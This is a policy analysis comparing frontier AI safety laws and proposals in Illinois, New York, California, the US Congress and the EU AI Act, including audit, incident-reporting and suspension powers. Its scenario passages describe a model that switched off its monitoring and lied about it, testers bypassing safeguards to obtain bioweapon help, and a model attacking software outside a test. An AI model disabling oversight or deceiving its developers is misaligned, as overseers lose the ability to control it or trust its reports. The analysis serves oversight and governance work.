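Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

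Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have an annual audit from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. According to the California committee's analysis, the bill that reached the governor gave auditors access to everything they reasonably needed. It required them to report on whether the developer had substantially complied with the law, explain any material departures, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose their own conflicts of interest. It also allowed the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency to see the full report, and required the company to publish a summary.

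The Illinois audit requirement addresses several complaints about the White House Accord, whose audits can remain private and carry no penalty. But the company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor checks compliance with the law, which largely means checking whether the company followed the framework it wrote.

A yearly audit can't keep up with releases. At OpenAI's 2026 release pace, an auditor arriving in December would study some decisions about models that customers had already used for months. The findings could still improve the company's next decision if the auditor looked for weaknesses in the process as well as missing paperwork.

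### New York drops its ban on unreasonable risk

New York came closest to forbidding dangerous releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing permission in advance. The attorney general could have sued them for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

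Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments, in bill S.8828, rewrote the act along the lines of SB 53, removed the ban, and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

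Developers reasonably complained that the old clause didn't specify how much risk was unreasonable. A company might have released a model in good faith and then faced a court that knew how badly things had turned out. But courts apply the same vague standard to carmakers and doctors, and a vague duty can still make a company hesitate. Without the clause, a release breaks the amended New York law only if the developer violates another duty, such as following its framework or telling the truth about the risks.

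The three states have similar laws that centre on published safety frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that do the same. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and some bills in Congress would override state laws.

### A flaw found a week before launch

Suppose a developer had revenue of $600 million in 2027, which makes it large enough for all three laws to apply in full, and plans to launch a frontier model on 15 March 2028. On 8 March, its testers find a way to bypass the model's safeguards and get expert help with a biological weapon.

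The developer has no duty to report the flaw in California because nobody has been hurt, the developer hasn't lost control of the model, and the model hasn't deceived anyone. Illinois and New York use similar definitions, so the developer probably wouldn't have to report it there either.

The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments by launch day, and it can't claim that the safeguards work when it knows they don't. It may redact details of the technique to protect the public. It must also follow its framework, so launching on time breaks the law if the framework forbids releasing a model with this weakness. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which this company earns in about 15 hours. The launch is lawful if the framework allows the chief executive to accept the risk and he does so after the required review.

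Suppose the testers also discover on 8 March that the model switched off its monitoring during ordinary engineering work and lied about it, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company would have to report this as a critical safety incident.

| | California | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report due | 23 March, eight days after launch | About 11 March, four days before launch | About 11 March, four days before launch |
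| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | Not required | Every year | Not required |
| Official power to stop the launch over the flaw | None | None | None |

Illinois requires the report to reach both the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Officials in Illinois and New York would therefore hear about the problem before the public could use the model. They could ask the company to wait, as federal officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, but these laws don't let them order a delay. They might seek an emergency court order under another law, but they would have four days to find such a law and persuade a judge.

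New York's original clause could have made either launch unlawful because of the danger itself. Under the laws that passed, whether a launch is lawful depends largely on what the company wrote in its framework before it knew about the flaw. The Illinois auditor might not review the decision until months after the launch, and would check it against that same framework.

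## Proposals in Congress for power to block a release

No American law gives an official a clear power to stop the release of a frontier model because it is dangerous. The state laws don't include such a power, the June executive order avoids creating one, and the Commerce Department relied on a contested reading of export control law when it took Claude Fable 5 offline. Several proposals in Congress would create this power, or at least require developers to let the government examine models before release. Depending on the proposal, an intelligence agency, a cabinet secretary or a federal judge would make the decision.

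A U.S. Senate bill proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department as early as December 2024. But most of the proposals date from the second half of 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face, and Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

### Review by the National Security Agency

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to write rules requiring developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Developers would have to do the same before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious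 cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas the voluntary framework from June covers only hacking.

The review would last 30 days, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the government could extend it once by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

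That default rule protects companies if the office fails to review their submissions in time. But it also means that an alarming discovery has no effect until the NSA finishes its review. Reviewers who were running late might issue sweeping recommendations on the last day just to avoid losing their chance to act. Developers would also have an incentive to provide faulty test versions, since a reviewer who spends two weeks trying to get one to work has only two weeks left. The Commerce Department could address this by starting the review period only once the NSA has working access.

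In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Gottheimer argues that compulsion is needed because nobody can count on every company to cooperate with the government, though he expects good companies to do so, as he thinks Anthropic did over Mythos. He also told an audience in Washington in November that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

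The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, proposed by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the NSA a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA would then share security guidance, described in the bill as voluntary, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. A company that skipped the review would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, but only after the attorney general had given it seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. A full year of minimum fines would total $36.5 million, which a leading developer could easily afford, although the bill sets no maximum.

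Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar a company from deploying an advanced model unless the company takes part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and supplies the material the department asks for. A company that met these conditions could still launch a model that did badly in the tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the senators consider the bill's attention to extreme scenarios a strength, while the White House warns that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the country's position against China.

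### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July with two more members from each party. The bill would let developers release models without waiting for a review. Private evaluators would monitor the biggest developers continuously, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency.

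Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. It would have to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, which auditors under the White House Accord can avoid doing. The bill defines safeguards as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The principle is sensible, but there is no agreed method for weighing faster drug research against a small chance of mass deaths, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree.

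Developers would choose their own evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, so they could look for a lenient one, which was also a concern of critics of California's SB 813. The FRONTIER Act addresses this better than SB 813 does. If a model turned out not to be acceptably safe after an evaluator had approved it, the department would have to revoke the evaluator's licence, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But licensed evaluators would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

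An evaluator who concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. With or without a referral, the Secretary can order any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. A company that ignores an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully ignores one could go to prison for up to ten years.

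The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to overturn an order that bypassed the procedure. However, the bill might not prevent another suspension like the one in June, which Commerce justified by citing the danger that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. In a similar case, officials could argue that they were controlling exports rather than responding to an imminent catastrophe, and a judge would have to determine their real reason.

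Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act the same week. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency power to order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, and would require companies to build the technical means to comply. That requirement is useful whoever gives the orders, because no existing law guarantees that a developer can shut its systems down. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act as written, the FRONTIER Act's provision making its procedure the only one would put Homeland Security's power in doubt.

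### Anthropic's draft and the federal judge

Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico story of 16 October, describes evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its models. Companies could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

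The department could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend its development, release or internal use. The government could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

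Having a judge check the Commerce Department's power would make it harder for a White House to punish a company by calling its model dangerous, because the president can fire the Commerce Secretary but not a federal judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this check after the June suspension, though the argument for it doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. But involving a judge would slow the government down, and the judge would probably know little about how these models work.

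### One disputed finding, four timetables

Suppose a very large developer gives a reviewer a new model on 1 March and wants to launch it as soon as the law allows. On 25 March the reviewer finds that the model can break into well-defended networks without human help. The developer replies that its safeguards will keep customers from using this ability.

| | Who decides | Dates | Who has to prove their case | Release in the meantime |
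|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Review ends 31 March, or 30 April if extended | In practice, the developer has to satisfy the NSA | No, unless the NSA misses its deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Referral due 28 March | The Secretary at a hearing, the developer in court | Yes, until the Secretary issues an order |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Report due 28 March if the assessment ends on the 25th | Presumably the government, which asks for the suspension | Yes, until the judge orders a halt |
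| Warner's bill | The developer | Launch allowed from 22 March | Nobody | Yes |

Under Warner's bill, the model could be on sale three days before anyone found the problem, and the developer could ignore any advice the NSA sent. The result would be much the same under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill if the developer had taken part in the programme as required.

The American AI Security Act gives the NSA six more days to finish, or 36 with the extension. If the agency recommends stronger safeguards within that time, the developer generally has to add them even if it disagrees. If the NSA hasn't finished its recommendations by the end of 30 April, the developer can launch on 1 May with the dangerous ability intact. MeriTalk mentions no special appeal process. A developer that sued under ordinary administrative law would generally have to show that the agency had acted unlawfully or unreasonably,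 which is hard when the agency's evidence is technical and partly secret.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could launch on 25 March or earlier. Suppose the evaluator refers the model on 28 March and the Secretary issues a provisional order the same day. The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this if the danger is too immediate. If the developer asks for a hearing at once, the Secretary has until 27 April to decide, and must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary also appoints the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own order.

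If the Secretary loses the argument or does nothing more, the order lapses by 4 May. If the Secretary instead issues a final order on 27 April, it lasts until 26 July, and the Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time with a new finding for each renewal. The developer can go to court only after a final order, unless it claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The judge can overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order normally stays in force while the case continues.

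A company could therefore wait a month for its first ordinary court hearing. The June suspension of Fable lasted 18 days, so an equivalent order under the FRONTIER Act could end before a judge reviewed it. The company would still be much better off than Anthropic was in June, because an order would have to describe the circumstances that create the risk and state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary would also have to send the order to Congress within three days and respond within 14 days to a request to lift it. Those duties cover much of what the four House members had to ask Lutnick after the fact.

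Anthropic's draft reverses the order and puts the court before the suspension. No deadline for the judge is known so far. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, but the government would need to have its evidence ready, and in this case the developer has a plausible answer about its safeguards. If the judge wanted to hear experts from both sides, customers could be using the model for weeks before the ruling, and the ruling would come too late to withdraw the weights if the developer had already published them.

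### How imminent is imminent?

Critics can fairly ask whether an official could ever meet these thresholds. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but also called it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

The figures of $1 billion and 50 people in both proposals may be less of an obstacle than they appear, because they describe the harm a model might do. The government doesn't have to wait for a disaster, and a modest incident such as the Hugging Face attack could count as evidence that the next one might be far worse.

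The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. The reviewer in the March example knows what the model can do, but not whether anyone is about to do it. If "imminent" means an attack is close, an unreleased model will hardly ever qualify, because it has no customers yet, and the government would have to wait for the release it wanted to prevent. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A lawyer could argue that the risk is present as soon as a company is ready to sell a model with this ability. The developer's lawyer would answer that this reading gives the word "imminent" almost no effect. If Congress wants the power to apply before release, it should say so in the definition.

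The high thresholds are defensible because a low one would let officials halt a product worth billions over a narrow weakness like the one in Fable. Lesser problems can still lead to fines or a critical audit. The American AI Security Act partly avoids the choice between a high and a low threshold because the review comes first and the NSA can recommend a repair without predicting a catastrophe. But the act lets regulators define a covered model, and they could define it so narrowly that few models would need a review.

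### Who would do the work

If a developer may release its model once the deadline passes, the safeguard depends on whether the agency's staff can finish the review in time. Thirty days is much longer than the three that Apollo Research had for GPT-6 Astra, and reviewers can build many of their tests in advance. But if half a dozen developers released models as often as OpenAI did in 2026, and each substantial modification needed a new review, the NSA would often have several models to examine at once. The agency is also better equipped to assess hacking risks than risks involving pathogens.

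Congress could instead keep every model off the market until its review was complete. A shortage of reviewers would then delay developers and leave defenders waiting longer for better tools. Congress would be wiser to fund enough reviewers, since either default works badly without them.

An earlier and much longer draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times CAISI's current funding. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft but left the money out. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the funds each year.

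Private evaluators would do some of the work, but not immediately. The department has 180 days to write its licensing rules, and developers then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the department issued the first licence on the day the rules were due, compulsory assessments might not begin until August 2028. The Secretary's emergency power has no such waiting period, so for the first year or more the government could suspend models without the independent evidence the bill is meant to provide.

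### The price in state law

In return for federal oversight, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, Illinois and New York. The word "new" might preserve some existing duties, but the ban also covers enforcement, so the states would probably have to go to court to find out which ones survive.

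The June draft went further in one way. Insurance Journal reported that its general ban on state laws about model development would have barred states from requiring tests before release. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft within two days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The July bill would override state laws on fewer subjects, but permanently rather than for the three years in the June draft. Congress has shown little enthusiasm for such overrides. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one from a budget bill.

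Obernolte and Trahan argue that a single national standard would spare companies a patchwork of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes several of the bill's sponsors making this argument. The argument is weaker while the three state laws remain so similar. A better reason for states to support the bill is that it would let their attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue companies that break the reporting and assessment rules. This would help if a president's own officials refused to enforce those rules.

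The override covers state requirements for disclosure, audits, incident reports and approval before a release. New York's original clause, which forbade releases that created an unreasonable risk, required none of these. A state could arguably pass that rule again, even though it was the one developers disliked most.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including California's. The company wrote in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". Bullock's comparison casts doubt on whether the company's own proposal is strong enough to justify overriding those laws. In exchange, California's residents would gain a federal power that officials might seldom be able to use.

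### Large developers and small ones

Compulsory review tends to favour companies that can afford lawyers and security-cleared staff and can withstand two months of delay. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, replied that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone. He is right about the requirement to hire a licensed evaluator. A developer must have more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years before it has to submit a safety framework to the government, and the thresholds for hiring an evaluator are far higher.

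Because the bill exempts smaller firms, a start-up that spent $12 billion on training but had sold almost nothing would need neither a framework nor an evaluator, however capable its model was. The Secretary could still suspend the model, but would have to learn about the danger from another source. The bill also lets the department raise its thresholds for money and computing power but never lower them. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build dangerous models with less computing power, and only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover those models.

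The American AI Security Act classifies models by what they can do, so it treats a rich start-up and an established company alike. This is better for safety, but a 60-day wait would hurt the start-up more. Regulators could reduce that harm by reviewing small developers' models first or paying for the computing that the tests require.

### The new Congress and the veto

None of these bills was close to becoming law in December. The House had sent the American AI Security Act to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed Obernolte and Trahan's bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in Energy and Commerce in September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing AI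 agents. No vote appears to have followed. No member of Congress seems to have sponsored Anthropic's draft.

Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the outgoing Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a very different one. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and wants much stronger regulation, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate.

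Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so if the Democrats voted together they would need four Republicans. Several Republican senators, including Hawley, already favour action on AI. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as the work of "negative forces" and prefers voluntary agreements. Wiblin doubts that Congress could override him without either weakening the rules until they had little effect or waiting for an incident more shocking than the Hugging Face attack.

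Wiblin sees more promise in legislation that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and suggests using it to fund CAISSI. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. Wiblin also thinks that kill switches and compulsory incident reports might attract enough votes in both parties to override a veto. Gottheimer said in November that the next Congress should begin with national security and critical infrastructure, which would favour his own bill.

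Congress could also strike a bargain with the White House. Trump's officials have long wanted to rein in state AI laws but need Congress to do it. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would do that. Trump dislikes federal regulation, but he might accept a narrow emergency power in return. The new Democratic majority, however, has less reason to give up the state laws than the previous Republican majority did, particularly in exchange for a power that Trump's Commerce Secretary would control.

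## The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

Congress is debating whether an official should be able to stop a release. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand information about the most advanced models, test them, ask developers to change them or withdraw them from the market, and fine companies that refuse. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Developers don't need its permission to launch a model.

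### Which models the Act covers

The Act has rules for all general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two ways for a model to enter the stricter group. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing if it matches the most advanced models in capabilities or impact. Neither route depends on revenue, so the Act would cover a well-funded start-up without sales, to which most of SB 53 does not apply.

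*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, according to *Recital 112*, so the notice can fall due before training ends. The developer can argue in the notice that its model is an exception, but if the Commission disagrees, the stricter rules apply. The Commission must also publish a list of the models subject to those rules.

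Under Article 53, developers generally have to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, inform companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires them to test it adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft. Publishing such a model's weights under an open licence doesn't remove any of these duties. Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but hardly any of them are still at the frontier.

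Article 52 contains no approval step, so the Act does not require clearance before a public launch the way China does. But the early notice means the AI Office can start asking questions about a model months before customers hear of it.

The Act's duties depend on "placing on the market", which the Commission interprets as first making a model available in the EU, by any route. A preview for 20 companies would probably count if one of them were European. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a product or service for others. Lawyers could argue either way about whether it counts when a developer uses a new model only to help build the next one.

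### A gate that the developer operates

The Act states its duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to fulfil them. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), contains something close to a release gate. Under Measure 4.2, a company that signs commits to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If they aren't, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and it must also add protections and repeat the assessment.

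The company decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to define levels of risk in measurable terms, include at least one level that the model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

Measure 4.2 has no exception for a company whose rivals are going ahead. Anthropic signed the Code, yet in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause, largely because of what rivals might do. A company could try to reconcile such a policy with the Code by taking competition into account when it defines acceptable risk. The Commission would then have to decide whether this was a fair reading of the Code or an attempt to evade it.

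Two documents go to the AI Office. The first is the company's safety framework. The company must finalise it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The second is a Model Report, which the company must write before it places the model on the market. It includes:

- a detailed case that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that case would fail
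- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- all test results that bear on the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their limitations
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months
- any available reports from outside evaluators.

The random samples are a good idea because the company can't choose flattering ones, but five is a small number. In UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, the model attacked software outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and a random sample of five would have been slightly more likely than not to include none of those 60. The Code also requires the company to include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and to supply more samples if the AI Office asks.

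Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets its duties.

### When outsiders must test the model

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one already shown to be safe, or if the company can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

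Developers should find it hard to claim the first exception for a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors. The second could apply much more widely, because qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer in a hurry might truthfully report that no suitable evaluator was available. If the Commission readily accepted such reports, developers would be able to skip the check just when they were releasing models fastest.

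The Code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access before a launch, but doesn't specify what this means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They warn that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

The rules for testing after release are more specific. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies.

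A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, but can delay it longer if publishing would materially increase the risk. If the Code covers SecureBio's reviews, these rules would improve on SecureBio's current terms with Anthropic, which let the company refuse permission to publish.

### From a question to a fine

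Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation a developer must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If a developer's answers aren't enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to test the model and can request access to it by any appropriate technical means, including access to source code. UK AISI and CAISI, by contrast, can test a closed model before release only if its developer agrees.

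Article 93 contains the strongest power. It lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat this condition and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission needs less evidence to request a withdrawal than to request better safeguards. A developer would surely contest this odd result in court.

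A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Anthropic made promises to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to get Fable 5 back, but under Article 93 the Commission would need a formal decision to make such promises binding.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

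A company thus gets a hearing and review by a judge, and Anthropic had neither before its June suspension. But these articles set no deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation and include no separate emergency procedure. The remedy they provide if a developer ignores a request to withdraw a model is a fine, and the model could stay online during the dispute.

### The first binding requests

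In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission called the AI Office's "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserved formal powers for cases where the dialogues weren't sufficient.

The dialogues had not always produced access, which depended on the company. In May 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting to test it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. UK AISI had already tested the model twice by agreement. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its cyber model without being asked.

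The Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The second, on copyright and data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

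Sources differ on what the figure of 30 covers. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) applied it to companies answering questions about safety. If Mondaq's more precise account is right, nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows how many developers had to answer those questions. The Commission did not at first name any recipients, but a cash.ch headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

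The attacks by AI agents that summer had prompted the safety requests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was also building secure environments to test advanced models itself and was in close contact with both companies about it. A spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control.

On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a restriction or a fine. It is unclear whether it took further action before December.

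### Deterrence and its limits

A regulator that acts mostly after release doesn't delay developers who behave well. It doesn't need to examine every model, so it can't create a queue, and it can focus on the developers whose reports look weakest. The American AI Security Act would delay every covered model by up to 60 days, including harmless ones.

These powers work only if developers expect the regulator to catch violations and the penalty to hurt. The largest possible fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of revenue. A developer that expected a six-week delay to cost more than that might launch and risk the fine. Losing the European market would hurt far more, so a credible threat to withdraw a model from that market is more useful than the fine.

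Political pressure from the United States also weakens the threat of enforcement. In July 2026, after Brussels announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Nearly all the companies with the most capable models are American. In a letter, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

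Even a regulator that acted immediately would be too late to prevent some harms. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on 1 March, and on 10 March the Scientific Panel warns that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The Commission could ask for a recall the same day, but thousands of people might already have copies. A model that runs on the company's servers is easier to withdraw, as the June suspension in the United States showed, but someone could still do serious damage in the first few days.

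The early notice to the Commission helps here, because the AI Office could question a developer about its plan to publish weights before it was too late to change the plan. But the office would have to persuade the developer or send a formal request before launch, which the company might challenge.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, suggested a simpler rule. She said companies' warnings about AI might be partly marketing, but a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is a fair response to companies that warn of catastrophe while selling the product. But if the Commission treated such a warning as a reason to keep a model out of Europe, developers would have a strong incentive to play down dangers in their reports. OpenAI publicly placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest danger level for hacking, and a regulator that relies on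 developers' reports should want them to keep making such disclosures.

### Thirty-six evaluators

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI needed five months to build a single hard cyber test. The EU unit has to read Model Reports, check replies to its requests and build a testing facility, so with 36 staff it will struggle to evaluate many models in depth.

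The AI Office has some help. The Brussels Times reported that the Scientific Panel has 60 members and that the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate advises the Office as its lead scientist. But outside experts with other jobs can't replace permanent staff who know a developer's systems. The Commission also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. These may prove the most useful help, since an employee who knows that a company's report leaves out a bad result can save an evaluator weeks of searching.

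Companies that haven't signed the Code will take up more of the team's time. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has not promised to bring in outside evaluators before a launch or to follow the Code's format for reports. The AI Office would have to judge whether whatever Meta does instead is good enough, with no agreed list to check it against. Signing also has a small legal advantage, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

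The AI Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, so the Commission would have a much weaker claim to examine a model that its developer keeps out of the EU. Europeans would lose a useful tool but could still be harmed by it, because an attacker elsewhere could use the model against a hospital in Lyon, for example.

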